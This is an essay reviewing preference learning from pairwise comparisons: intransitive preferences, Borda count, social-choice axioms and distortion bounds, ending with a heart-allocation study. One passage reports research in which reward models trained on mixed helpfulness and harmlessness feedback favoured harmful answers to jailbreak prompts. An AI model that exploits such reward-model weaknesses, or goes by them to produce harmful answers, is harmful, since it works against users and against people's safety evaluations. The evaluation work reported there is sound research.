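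Ranking takes longer, however. Zintgraf and colleagues had 50 people on Mechanical Turk compare job offers that differed in salary, days at home and length of probation. They followed a written description of someone else's preferences, so the researchers could calculate how good each choice was. In one minute, participants answered about 15 pairwise questions but only 8 to 10 ranking or grouping questions. All the formats led to similar utility. Participants most often named ranking as the format they would want in a decision tool, even though slightly more of them found it too much effort.

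Two traffic experts in Amsterdam then used the tool on a real problem with 75 signal settings and 11 metrics. Both preferred ranking, and were satisfied after 8 and 12 ranking questions, compared with 22 and 20 pairwise comparisons. They chose the same setting when ranking but different ones when comparing pairs. Two people are too few to establish much, but a director with only a few systems to consider might well prefer to see them all in one list.

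*Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* adds a simpler question about which metric of a bundle most needs to improve. Under a linear utility function, the answer would be the same for every bundle, so the question would be worth asking only once. The paper uses a utility function that depends on the weakest metric relative to its weight, so the answer varies between bundles. As with questions about importance, the answer also depends on how the analyst has scaled the metrics.

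### Feedback in plain language

A director might prefer to explain what she wants in her own words, such as "I can live with lower savings, but never let urgent cases fall below 60%." That one statement settles many comparisons. In *LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a language model asks the stakeholder questions and uses her replies to predict which of two observed outcomes she would prefer, for up to 64 pairs in each round. A Gaussian process learns from these predicted comparisons and guides the choice of the next experiments, much as it would if the stakeholder had made the comparisons herself.

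One message per round could do better than 8 to 16 error-free comparisons, averaged over ten test problems. The advantage was largest in the first rounds and shrank as experiments accumulated. Kobalczyk and colleagues also had the language model score each outcome from 0 to 1. Its predicted comparisons gave more reliable estimates of utility than the scores did, which matches the pattern in many human studies.

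The stakeholder in these tests was another language model with a written description of the true utility function, so it could state its priorities and thresholds accurately, which most people find hard. Kobalczyk and colleagues say that studies with human decision-makers are still needed, and that it is difficult to compare the effort of writing a message with that of answering several paired questions. If the clinic's director mistakenly wrote that speed was "half of what matters", a language model might accept this, and the mistake would affect every comparison it predicted for her.

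## What if one person's answers fit no utility function?

Choosing questions well helps only if the director's answers come from a utility function. Random utility models allow her to make mistakes, but they still assign each bundle a single number. Her underlying preferences in such a model are therefore transitive, meaning that if she prefers B to A and A to C, she also prefers B to C. If she instead prefers B to A, A to C, and C to B, her preferences form a cycle, which no utility function can reproduce, however flexible.

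### How several metrics produce a cycle

Cycles can come from a sensible rule. Suppose the director cares about all three metrics and picks whichever bundle scores higher on more of them. With three bundles scored from 1 to 3 on each metric, she can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

| She picks | over | because it is better on |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 1) | (2, 1, 3) | speed and urgent cases |
| (2, 1, 3) | (1, 3, 2) | speed and savings |
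| (1, 3, 2) | (3, 2, 1) | urgent cases and savings |

A Bradley-Terry fit scores the three bundles equally, because each has won once and lost once. It gives each bundle a 50% chance of winning any comparison, and would do so even if she had repeated the same three answers a hundred times. Fitting weights on the metrics also produces a tie. The differences between chosen and rejected bundles are (1, 1, −2), (1, −2, 1) and (−2, 1, 1), which add up to zero, so their effects on the weights cancel. The best fit is equal weights, under which all three bundles tie. Although she is certain of every answer, the analyst would conclude that she has no preference among the bundles and answers at random.

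May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, looked for this pattern among 62 college students, who chose between hypothetical marriage partners two at a time. From best to worst, the partners ranked x, y, z for intelligence; y, z, x for beauty; and z, x, y for wealth. Seventeen students (27%) preferred x to y, y to z and z to x, the cycle that results from picking whoever wins on two qualities out of three. Bradley-Terry noise makes a cycle equally likely to run in either direction, so it would almost never produce 17 cycles in the same direction. May concluded that utility theory cannot represent many people's preferences even approximately. That seems too strong, since 45 students had no cycle and each student answered only once. *Transitive Mate Preferences*, a later experiment with repeated choices between potential partners, found that transitive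 models fitted better than intransitive ones.

Cycles can also arise if the director ignores small differences. Suppose she decides on speed when the gap in speed is larger than 0.35, and otherwise on savings. She picks B over A, and A over C, because the speeds in each pair are close and the option she picks saves more. But C leads B on speed by 0.4, so she picks C over B. If the weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, the best linear fit to these answers is (0.45, 0.20, 0.35), which makes A, B and C tie. This fit gives urgent cases a weight of 0.20, although she never considered them in her choices.

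Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, designed two experiments to find people who use such a rule. One experiment used five gambles, from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. Neighbouring gambles had similar chances of winning, so he expected some people to choose between them by prize, but to choose between gambles far apart by the chance of winning. He screened 18 Harvard students, kept the eight who seemed prone to this, and had them choose 20 times between each pair. One student picked the gamble with the larger prize in 75% to 85% of choices between neighbours, but in only 15% of choices between the two extremes. Six of the eight had cycles in their majority choices, and Tversky judged five of these statistically significant.

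The other experiment is closer to the clinic. Students compared college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility, and Tversky kept 15 of 36 students after screening. Their majority choices formed cycles, which none of the students had noticed, in 31% of the sets of three applicants, compared with the 20% he expected from transitive preferences with noise.

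He also showed that cycles don't require anyone to ignore anything. Suppose the director compares two bundles metric by metric, turns each difference into an advantage or disadvantage, and adds these up. She then prefers x to y if

φ₁(v₁(x₁) − v₁(y₁)) + φ₂(v₂(x₂) − v₂(y₂)) + φ₃(v₃(x₃) − v₃(y₃)) > 0

where each φ sets how much a difference of a given size counts. If every φ is a straight line, this is the same as an additive utility function. Tversky proved that with three or more metrics, any other shape produces a cycle somewhere. The bundles in the table show why. In each pair, one bundle leads by 1 on two metrics and trails by 2 on the third. If all the metrics have the same φ and a gap of 2 counts for less than twice as much as a gap of 1, she goes round the cycle. If it counts for more than twice as much, she goes round the other way.

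Tversky thought people were more likely to choose this way when a display shows the options one metric at a time than when it shows one whole option at a time. A table that lines up two bundles metric by metric may therefore encourage a way of choosing that no utility function can describe.

### Cycles or changing preferences?

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that most of this evidence shows people changing their minds. They imagine an academic who meets her student at one of three places, x, y and z. Given two of them, she always picks the one nearer to where she has just taught. She teaches in three buildings, and the places, listed from nearest to farthest, are xyz from the first, yzx from the second and zxy from the third. Over a term she picks x over y, y over z, and z over x, each two thirds of the time. Her majority choices form a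 cycle, although she had a consistent ranking at every moment.

Their test allows for such changes. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three answers in a cycle, so however a person switches between rankings,

P(x over y) + P(y over z) + P(z over x) ≤ 2

Six of Tversky's eight students broke limits of this kind, but only one by more than sampling error could explain. Regenwetter and colleagues also reanalysed 107 sets of answers pooled across people, and four broke the limits significantly. They then repeated the gambling experiment with 18 unscreened people, using three sets of gambles. One person broke the limits significantly, on two of the three sets, which is no more than chance would produce.

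This is a strong reply to the claim that people commonly have cyclic preferences, but it doesn't fix the analyst's model. Bradley-Terry and Thurstone's Case V both assume a single utility for each option, so neither can produce a cycle of three options in which each option wins two thirds of its comparisons with the next. The test is also lenient, because a director with a real cycle who slipped on a third of her answers would have the same frequencies as the academic.

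Response times may help to tell whether a cycle is due to noise or to nontransitive preferences. Close choices are slow and error-prone, so a cycle due to noise should contain some slow choices. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, checked this in two earlier experiments on gambles. Participants' majority choices formed 21% of the possible cycles in the first experiment and 15% in the second. Every choice was faster than the participant's median in 54% of those cycles in the first and 90% in the second.

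Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also applied a stricter test, the time-limit condition from *Time Will Tell*, to every link in a cycle. One participant's cycle, with majorities of 65%, 90% and 60%, passed, but another's, with 55%, 80% and 60%, did not. They conclude that a substantial share of the cycles are genuine, though majorities as small as 60% could easily be sampling error. The most frequent cycles ran in the opposite direction to Tversky's. People repeatedly gave up a little prize money for a slightly better chance of winning, then reversed all those trades in one large step.

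Whether studies find cycles depends heavily on the options they offer. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, built lotteries to provoke cycles and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern, even after allowing for noise. But Birnbaum (2010) found few people whose risky choices fitted any rule of Tversky's threshold type. Most of this research concerns gambles, so it is weak evidence of how often a clinic director's answers would form a cycle. It does suggest that an analyst is unlikely to find a cycle without looking for one.

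### Departures that a linear fit hides

Other habits leave the director's preferences transitive but don't suit a linear function. They are harder to notice, because the fit can look perfect.

Suppose she rejects any system with less than 0.6 on urgent cases unless every option falls short, and otherwise picks the fastest. Researchers call such a rule non-compensatory, because no gain elsewhere makes up for missing the cut-off. She ranks the four systems C, B, A, D, the same order that the weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) produce. An analyst who fitted those weights would predict all six comparisons correctly, but would then recommend a new system at (1, 0.5, 1), with a utility of 0.85 against C's 0.70, and she would refuse it. An additive function with a step at 0.6 would avoid the mistake, but only if the analyst had asked about bundles on both sides of the step.

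She may also ignore a metric, perhaps because there are too many to think about. A linear fit gives that metric a weight near zero, which predicts her answers but wrongly implies that she wouldn't mind how bad it became. Attention can also shift within a conversation. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews about which of two patients should receive a kidney. One participant got stuck on how much each patient would be able to work, "even though I said that shouldn't matter".

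Metrics that interact cause a different error. In the earlier example of the extra doctor, the director picks the system that protects urgent cases when savings are low and the faster system when savings are high. The differences between chosen and rejected bundles are (−0.4, 0.3, 0) and (0.4, −0.3, 0), which sum to zero. Under a linear fit, she would appear indifferent in both cases, and savings would appear irrelevant to her choice. Adding the product of speed and savings to the regression as a fourth variable fixes this. The one extra coefficient is enough to reproduce both answers, and the likelihood stays concave.

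Finally, her answers may depend on what she has already seen. After a run of bundles with savings of 0.9, a system that saves 0.5 may look worse than it would have at the start. A linear fit doesn't account for question order, so it would treat this effect as part of her weights. Shuffling the questions at least stops the effect from pushing all the answers in one direction. The other options offered can also matter. Butler and Pogrebna found that people's choices from larger sets of lotteries were systematically inconsistent with their choices from smaller sets.

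### Answers that change from day to day

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured how often people contradict themselves. Participants recruited online decided which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. They answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions appeared in every session, with the features reordered and the patients sometimes on opposite sides of the screen. The patients differed on features such as the years of life they would gain and how many dependents they had, with up to four features in one study and five in the other. The analysis covers only participants who answered at least half of the questions, which left 19 and 52 people in the two studies, respectively.

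On questions where almost everyone favoured the same patient, participants gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time. On the three questions that divided people in the larger study, they did so 86% to 88% of the time. This measure can't fall below 50%, so it overstates people's consistency. Given how much participants varied, the same person's answers to one of these three questions on two occasions would differ roughly 17% to 20% of the time, which is close to the rate for the least consistent painting expert. Only five of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time to all six questions.

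Much of this looks like the noise in a random utility model. Participants' answers were less stable when the fitted priorities of the two patients were close (a correlation of 0.43), and participants took longer over their unusual answers. This makes it harder to choose questions, because the close comparisons that reveal most about the weights also get the least reliable answers.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. In the larger study, linear models from two sessions of the same person agreed on 83% of all possible pairs, while models of two different people agreed on 78%. Models from two sessions of a simulated person who applied one fixed rule agreed on 89%. They take the gap between 83% and 89% as evidence that people change how they decide. But the simulated person made no errors, so ordinary noise would explain at least part of the gap. The comparison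 between people also used all of each person's sessions, which makes those models more precise and inflates the 78%.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with eight features and 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question, and more often when the question involved more trade-offs. The models from two sessions agreed less when the sessions were further apart. The correlation between agreement and the time between sessions was only −0.12, but it should have been zero if the changes were pure noise.

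The changes also affected prediction. Individual models' error rates were about 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group of participants than for the most stable. In the least stable group, a model trained on one session usually became less accurate as participants answered more questions. Some decline is unsurprising, because Keswani and colleagues defined this group by its instability.

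### Is there a preference to find?

One explanation for these results is that the director has a stable preference and each answer measures it with error. This fits the evidence that the answers agreed almost perfectly on easy questions and changed mostly on close calls. If so, the analyst should ask more questions and pool the answers, since the errors will average out.

The other explanation is that people partly construct their preferences while answering. The director may have firm views about extremes, such as a clinic that leaves most urgent patients waiting, but may not have decided how much savings she would give up for speed until someone asks. Pooling her answers would then mix those from before and after she made up her mind, and the questions themselves would influence what she decided. It would also be less surprising that scores and comparisons can imply different weights.

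Keswani and colleagues note that people may start with complicated rules and simplify them with practice. The more consistent participants did rely on fewer features in later sessions. Their later answers are the ones to use if they had worked out what mattered to them, but the earlier answers are better if they were tired of reading eight features. Researchers can't tell which happened from the choices alone, so Keswani and colleagues want them to collect people's reasons as well. But asking for reasons can also change people's views. In the interviews, it led two participants to change their minds about whether a patient's dependents should count.

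Both explanations can be true. Noise seems to account for most of the changes over two weeks, while the slow drift between sessions suggests that some people's preferences were still forming. The clinic could easily guard against this by asking a few practice questions first and leaving those answers out of the fit.

### Checks the analyst can run

The simplest check is to repeat a few questions, preferably on another day and with the two systems' positions swapped. If the director changes her answer mainly when the fitted utilities are close, a random utility model is reasonable. If she reverses choices where the fitted utilities are far apart, either the model is missing something or her preferences have changed.

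Repeating comparisons also shows how accurately any utility function could predict her held-out choices. Suppose she gives the same answer twice on 80% of pairs. If she is equally uncertain about every pair, she gives her usual answer 89% of the time, so no model can predict more than 89% of her choices. If she is certain about 60% of the pairs and tosses a coin for the rest, the limit is 80%. A fitted function that predicts 79% of her choices may therefore be close to the limit, but one that predicts only 65% is clearly the wrong shape.

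To look for cycles, the analyst must ask about all three pairs in some sets of three. Good candidates are bundles like those in the first table, or a chain in which one metric changes by small steps. One cycle proves little, because a director who follows the Bradley-Terry model with σ = 0.1 would produce a cycle among A, B and C 22% of the time, half in each direction. The analyst should repeat the questions behind any cycle, spacing them out. If the cycle keeps appearing in the same direction, noise around a single utility function is a poor explanation. If the frequencies of the three choices that form the cycle also add up to well over 2, a ranking that changes between questions is a poor explanation too.

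The last check is to fit a more flexible model beside the linear one and compare their held-out accuracy. Equal accuracy is weak evidence for the linear model, as the director with a cut-off showed. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) fitted kidney-allocation choices with models that learn a decision rule for each feature, and these predicted about as well as other models or better. When two models predict equally well, the analyst can search for a pair of bundles on which they disagree and ask the person to choose between them. For the director with a cut-off, the single question of C against (1, 0.5, 1) would distinguish the two models.

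### Models without transitivity

If the cycles are real, the analyst can drop the assumption that each bundle has its own utility. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use an older idea that replaces the utility difference u(x) − u(y) with a function of both bundles, v(x, y), which measures how strongly the person prefers x to y. The function only has to satisfy v(y, x) = −v(x, y). Tversky's metric-by-metric rule fits this form, as do theories in which people anticipate regret about the option they turned down.

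A simple version for three metrics adds three terms to the linear model:

v(x, y) = β·(x − y) + γ₁(x₂y₃ − x₃y₂) + γ₂(x₃y₁ − x₁y₃) + γ₃(x₁y₂ − x₂y₁)

Putting v into the logistic formula gives a regression with six coefficients instead of three, which is no harder to fit. If β is zero and each γ is −1, v equals 3 for every answer in the first table, so the model gives each one a probability of 95%, compared with 50% at best under the linear model.

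Without a utility function, there is no number to maximise. If the director prefers B to A, A to C and C to B, she would rather have one of the other options whichever one the analyst recommends. *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons* (Rubinstein and Segal, 2012) describes such decision-makers as paralysed when they face more than two options. Minimax regret and EUBO don't help, because both are calculated from utilities.

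The analyst could recommend the system that wins the most comparisons, but the result then depends on which systems are on the list. Under the rule with a threshold of 0.35 for speed, A, B and C win one comparison each. If the analyst adds D, which loses to A and C but beats B, then A and C have two wins each and B still has one, so B is no longer tied for first, even though nobody was going to choose D.

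It may be better to show the director her cycle before fitting a model to her answers. One of Tversky's students, shown his own cycle, said "I must have made a mistake somewhere", but after hearing the threshold rule explained, he called it a reasonable way to choose. The director might also want to correct an answer, or she might stand by all three. If she stands by them, the analyst can ask her to pick one from A, B and C together. That would settle this decision but wouldn't give the analyst a rule for the next one.

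## What happens when several people's answers are pooled?

A group's choices can form a cycle even if every member has a consistent ranking. If three people who each care about a different metric vote on the earlier bundles (3, 2, 1), (2, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 2), they produce the same cycle by two votes to one.

Pooled answers can also mislead when there are only two options. Suppose 60% of a group prefer A to B by 1 unit of utility, and 40% prefer B to A by 5 units. B's average utility is higher by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 units. But if nobody makes mistakes, A wins 60% of the comparisons, so a single Bradley-Terry model fitted to everyone's answers treats the minority's answers as errors and ranks A above B.

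Mistakes can help the pooled model here. If everyone follows the Bradley-Terry model with σ = 1, the majority pick A only 73% of the time because their preference is mild, while the minority almost always pick B. A then wins 44% of the comparisons, so the pooled model correctly favours B. In this example, it gets the average wrong only when σ is below about 0.62.

### Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a pooled fit measures when it ignores relevant differences between people. If each option has its own value and the analyst compares every pair equally often, the fit ranks the options by Borda count, which comes from an eighteenth-century voting rule. An option's Borda count is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative:

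Borda(x) = average over the other options y of P(x over y)

This follows from Zermelo's fitting procedure. When the procedure converges, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. An option's predicted wins rise with its fitted value, so options with more wins must have higher fitted values.

Suppose a board of ten runs the clinic. Six members have the director's weights, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and four have (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). All ten answer every question without error.

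| System | Share preferring it to A | to B | to C | to D | Borda count | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0% | 40% | 60% | 0.33 | 0.588 |
| B | 100% | – | 40% | 60% | 0.67 | 0.640 |
| C | 60% | 60% | – | 60% | 0.60 | 0.596 |
| D | 40% | 40% | 40% | – | 0.40 | 0.568 |

The pooled fit ranks B first, although 60% of the board prefer C. This seems a reasonable compromise because B is everyone's second choice and has the highest average utility. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes this as typical of Borda count, which favours broadly acceptable options over those with narrower but stronger support. Critics object that Borda count also favours bland options.

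The rest of the ranking is harder to defend. The fit puts D above A, although both the majority and average utility favour A. If the analyst leaves A off the list, C's Borda count stays at 0.60 while B's falls to 0.50, so C comes first. B wins only if A is on the list, even though nobody on the board would choose A over B. Language models often produce many slightly different versions of one answer, so their developers face this problem too.

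Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that members also have a reason to misreport their preferences. If the six who like C best pretended to prefer A to B, B's count would fall to 0.47 and C would win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda count ranks options the same way as average utility if people's departures from the average are independent across options and follow the same reasonably well-behaved distribution for each. This condition fails when one option matters enormously to a few people. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly high-income students, who would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, which slightly helps the majority and seriously harms the students who need it. They also prove that when the differences between people are hidden from the algorithm and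 each answer follows the person's preference, no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility, even from unlimited comparisons.

The hidden difference can also be the criterion people used. In one dataset, some people had judged chatbot answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model on both sets of judgements and tested it on jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a chatbot give a harmful answer. The model scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of them, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness judgements. They then trained a model to estimate a range of possible utilities for each answer and ranked answers by the low end of that range. This reduced the rate to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

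### Breaking a unanimous preference

Pooling can do more harm when the analyst fits weights. Given the board's answers to all six questions about A, B, C and D, the most likely β is about (−1.6, 1.6, −1.8). Under these weights, faster access and higher savings both lower a system's score, although every member values both. The weights reproduce the Borda ranking of the four systems, but they would rank an improved version of B, at (0.6, 0.9, 0.7), below B.

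Requiring the weights to be non-negative rules out that mistake, but the best fit is then about (0.1, 0.9, 0), even though no member gives urgent cases a weight above 0.3. All ten members would prefer a new system at (0.8, 0.6, 0.9) to B, by at least 0.12, but B would still score higher under the fitted weights. The fit gives urgent cases too much weight because B and C, which have the most wins, are also the best on urgent cases, while the board's opposing views about speed and savings largely cancel out.

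This fit violates Pareto optimality, a condition from social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences. The condition requires that if everyone prefers x to y, the group's ranking must place x above y. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that linear Bradley-Terry fitting can violate it even for options that everyone has ranked, and so can fitting with any other loss from a broad class of convex losses. The paper's counterexample has two groups with nearly opposite rankings of three options, plus a near-copy of each option. Everyone prefers one of the copies to its original, but the fit ranks the original higher.

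Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain why. Disagreement between the groups keeps the weights from growing without limit. With the weights limited, misordering two nearly identical outcomes adds almost nothing to the loss, so the larger differences determine the direction of the weights. They also show that the problem persists with more flexible functions, including polynomials of any fixed degree and some small neural networks.

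Ge and colleagues' second condition is pairwise majority consistency. If some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and some set of weights can produce it, the method should return that ranking. The clinic's board has such a ranking (C, B, A, D), but the pooled fit doesn't return it. I worry less about this failure, because the majority's first choice, C, has a lower average utility than B.

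Both conditions can be met together. Ge and colleagues propose filling the ranking one place at a time, each time choosing the option that wins the most majority contests, provided that the resulting ranking respects every unanimous preference and can still be produced by some set of weights. Hollender and Kraiczy instead change the questions, and prove that under suitable assumptions a linear fit respects unanimity if the differences between the compared bundles are equally long and spread evenly over all directions, though the fit can still contradict a consistent majority. The six questions about the clinic's four systems are far from meeting this condition, so the analyst should add hypothetical bundles.

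These are mostly proofs that failures can happen, and they don't show how common they are. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives some evidence from real preference data. Its method had 16% fewer violations of the two conditions than a linear Bradley-Terry fit, so most of the violations remained.

### How much average utility can be lost?

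Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by distortion, which is the highest average utility any option offers divided by the average utility of what the method picks, in the worst case. A distortion of 5 means the group might get only a fifth of the average utility it could have had.

They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that each person follows the Bradley-Terry model with the same σ. Writing b for 1/σ, they prove that if each person answers one question, no method can guarantee a distortion below

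(b/2) × (1 + e^(−b))/(1 − e^(−b))

when there are many options, however many people answer.

The proof uses a small minority with a strong preference. Suppose σ = 0.1, and 9% of people give one option a utility of 1 and every other option 0, while the other 91% give that option 0 and every other option 0.02. The minority's preference is fifty times as strong, but it shifts their choice probabilities only ten times as far from 50%, because a probability can't exceed 100%. Every pair therefore splits almost exactly 50–50, and the pooled answers don't reveal which option is different, even though its average utility is 0.09 and that of each other option is 0.018.

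Gölz and colleagues also showed that Borda count, and so pooled Bradley-Terry fitting, has a distortion of at most the square of this formula. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) gives a limit of twice the formula, which is lower when σ is below about 0.26. The table uses whichever limit is lower.

| σ | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Limit for Borda count |
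|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 10.0 |

The new limit is nearly tight, because Gölz and colleagues had already found cases where Borda's distortion is close to b when b is large. Another method, maximal lotteries, achieves the lowest possible distortion. It picks an option at random, with probabilities chosen so that no other lottery beats it in more than half of comparisons on average.

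The guarantee for Borda count doesn't hold for language models, because developers usually keep the trained model close to an earlier one. With that restriction, the distortion of standard reward-model training can grow exponentially with b. Nash learning from human feedback, the language-model version of maximal lotteries, keeps its guarantee.

Actual losses may be much smaller than these worst cases. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) simulated comparisons from people's ratings of four coffees. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 in the group it served worst. Their method, which can serve different coffees to different groups, reduced this to 1.08. A chatbot could tailor its answers in the same way, but a clinic has to choose one appointment system for everyone.

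### Asking each person more than once

The lower limit for all methods assumes one answer per person, so an obvious reply is to ask for more. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, have each person answer the same question several times, estimate that person's utility gap, and average the gaps. If someone picks A in W out of d answers, one of their estimates of the gap is

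σ × [(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/W) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − W))]

where a bracket with no terms counts as zero. Someone with σ = 0.1 who picks A four times out of five would have an estimated gap of 0.1 × (2.08 − 1), or about 0.11. The estimate's bias shrinks exponentially as d grows. To rank options whose average utilities differ by at least Δ, the number of repeats per person therefore only has to grow in proportion to log(1/Δ), given enough people. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can do better than this in general.

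Even a few repeats would be a change from current practice. They cite a public dataset of 240,000 votes on language models from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three votes each.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows that response times can reveal a population's average preference even when the answers are anonymous, under a model in which everyone needs the same amount of evidence before deciding.

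The result for repeated answers also assumes that σ is known and the same for everyone. Suppose one person prefers B to A by 5 units and has a σ of 1, while another prefers B by 1 unit and has a σ of 0.2. Both pick B 99.3% of the time, so no number of comparisons can show that the first has the stronger preference and the second answers with less noise.

### One utility function per person

The analyst could instead fit separate weights for each member and average them. This needs more answers from each person, but unlike the pooled fit, the average can't violate a unanimous preference. If every member's weights favour x over y, any average of those weights does too.

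The analyst first has to put the members' weights on a common scale. Zilberstein and colleagues use two normalisations, one in which a person's weights add up to 1 and one in which the squares of the weights do. Both describe the same preferences for one person, but they can lead to different decisions for a group.

Suppose one member of a five-person board cares mostly about speed, with weights of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), and prefers C to B. The other four weight all three metrics equally and prefer B to C. The table shows the sum of their preferences under four normalisations.

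| What is set to be equal for everyone | Speed member's preference for C | Each other member's preference for B | Group's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the weights | 0.33 | 0.07 | C |
| Sum of the squared weights | 0.37 | 0.12 | B |
| Gap between best and worst of the four systems | 0.64 | 0.67 | B |
| Weight on savings | 6.60 | 0.20 | C |

The members' preferences are the same in every row, so the normalisation alone determines how much each person counts. Pairwise comparisons can't show which row is right because they don't fix the scale of anyone's utility function.

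Each row rests on an assumption about the members that the analyst would have to defend. Making the weights add up to 1 assumes that going from worst to best on every metric at once matters equally to everyone. The third row assumes the same about going from the worst system on the list to the best, so adding a terrible system could change how much each member counts. The last row assumes that a pound saved is worth the same to everyone, which gives a lot of influence to anyone who cares little about money. Averaging the fitted β values without normalising them is also a choice, since it gives more influence to members who answer more consistently.

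Pooling answers doesn't avoid the problem of deciding how much each person counts. With error-free answers and the evenly spread questions that Hollender and Kraiczy describe, symmetry implies that the pooled Bradley-Terry weights point in the same direction as the average of the members' weights under the second normalisation. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* shows that if everyone's squared weights add up to 1, one comparison per person is enough to identify that average, and two are enough to identify the whole distribution of weights, given enough people. This works because the normalisation has already fixed how much each person counts.

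The choice of scale doesn't always affect the decision, and the analyst can check whether it does. On the board of ten, B has the highest total utility as long as the six members who prefer C carry between 27% and 77% of the influence. Their share is 60% to 64% under the first three normalisations, so B wins under all three. If a pound is worth the same to everyone, their share is 82% and C wins. The analyst could show the board these figures and let its members decide how much influence each member should have.

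## How well does the method work with real stakeholders?

Researchers have tested most of the algorithms described so far on simulated stakeholders, whose true weights they chose. With real people, nobody knows the true weights, but researchers can still check whether a fitted utility function predicts answers it was not fitted to, and whether decisions based on it are better by some standard. The second check is harder because the obvious standard is the fitted function, and decisions based on that function would score well on it even if it were wrong.

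### Allocating donor hearts

Zilberstein and colleagues applied the whole method, from the first question to an optimised policy, to heart transplants in the United States. The current policy, which is under review, sorts patients into 68 priority tiers by medical status, blood match and distance from the donor, then ranks the patients in each tier by waiting time. With help from clinical experts, the researchers chose six metrics to describe the results of any such policy. The table shows the metrics, their scales from worst to best, and the two options on one screen of the questionnaire.

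| Metric | Scale | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor heart | 5 to 22 | 9.7 | 10.4 |
| One-year survival of waiting patients who get no transplant | 50% to 100% | 53.5% | 67.4% |
| Patients who get a transplant within a year | 40% to 100% | 77.1% | 75.2% |
| Transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities | 20% to 80% | 62.6% | 57.2% |
| Transplant rate for patients who are biologically hard to match | 20% to 80% | 26.0% | 26.8% |
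| Miles travelled per donor heart | 1,000 to 0 | 854 | 805 |

The screen also showed the differences as yearly totals. B would mean 692 fewer deaths on the waiting list but 95 fewer transplants. Respondents could pick A, B or "too close to call", and could add a written explanation.

The algorithm chose its questions in two phases. The first used cutting planes, as described earlier, for up to 30 questions. If the region of possible weights became small enough, the questions stopped there.

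Otherwise the algorithm moved on to sieving, which searches for a favourite bundle instead of cutting up the space of weights. In every bundle in the study, the squares of the scaled metrics added up to 1. Among such bundles, a stakeholder with a linear utility function most prefers the one whose metrics are in the same proportions as her weights, so finding that bundle reveals her weights. For the clinic's director, whose weights are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the favourite bundle would be (0.81, 0.49, 0.32).

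The algorithm starts the sieving phase with millions of candidate bundles and discards those that the first phase has already ruled out. It then repeats three steps:

1. Draw a small random sample of the remaining candidates, and add the current favourite.
2. Ask the stakeholder enough comparisons to sort the sample from best to worst.
3. Discard every candidate that this order proves to be no better than the new favourite.

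The third step works because utility is linear. If the stakeholder prefers x to y and y to z, then moving from x to y or from y to z lowers her utility. Any candidate that can be reached from x by a combination of those two moves must be worse than x, so the algorithm can discard it without asking her. When only a few candidates remain, she compares them directly.

Sieving has a limit on the expected number of questions, and the cutting-plane phase does not. Used alone, however, sieving needed over 100 questions in simulations. Combining the two phases took about as few questions as the procedure of Ge and colleagues, with 30% less error when answers were noisy.

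### Predicting new answers

Twenty-six members of academic communities completed the questionnaire, answering 39.8 questions on average (range 17 to 74). Each then compared ten more random pairs, which Zilberstein and colleagues used to test the fitted weights.

The weights predicted 75.8% of these answers correctly. Nearly every "too close to call" answer counts as an error here, because a fitted function almost never gives two bundles exactly equal utility. Excluding those answers, the accuracy was 80.0%, with a sampling error of about three percentage points.

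Zilberstein and colleagues also allowed a tolerance of 0.1, counting a prediction as correct unless the fitted function scored the chosen bundle more than 0.1 below the other. This raised the accuracy to 93.6%, again excluding the "too close to call" answers, so most of the errors were on close pairs. But the standard is generous. If the test pairs were spread evenly over the possible bundles, about half of them would differ by less than 0.1 under typical weights from this study, and random answers would count as correct about three quarters of the time.

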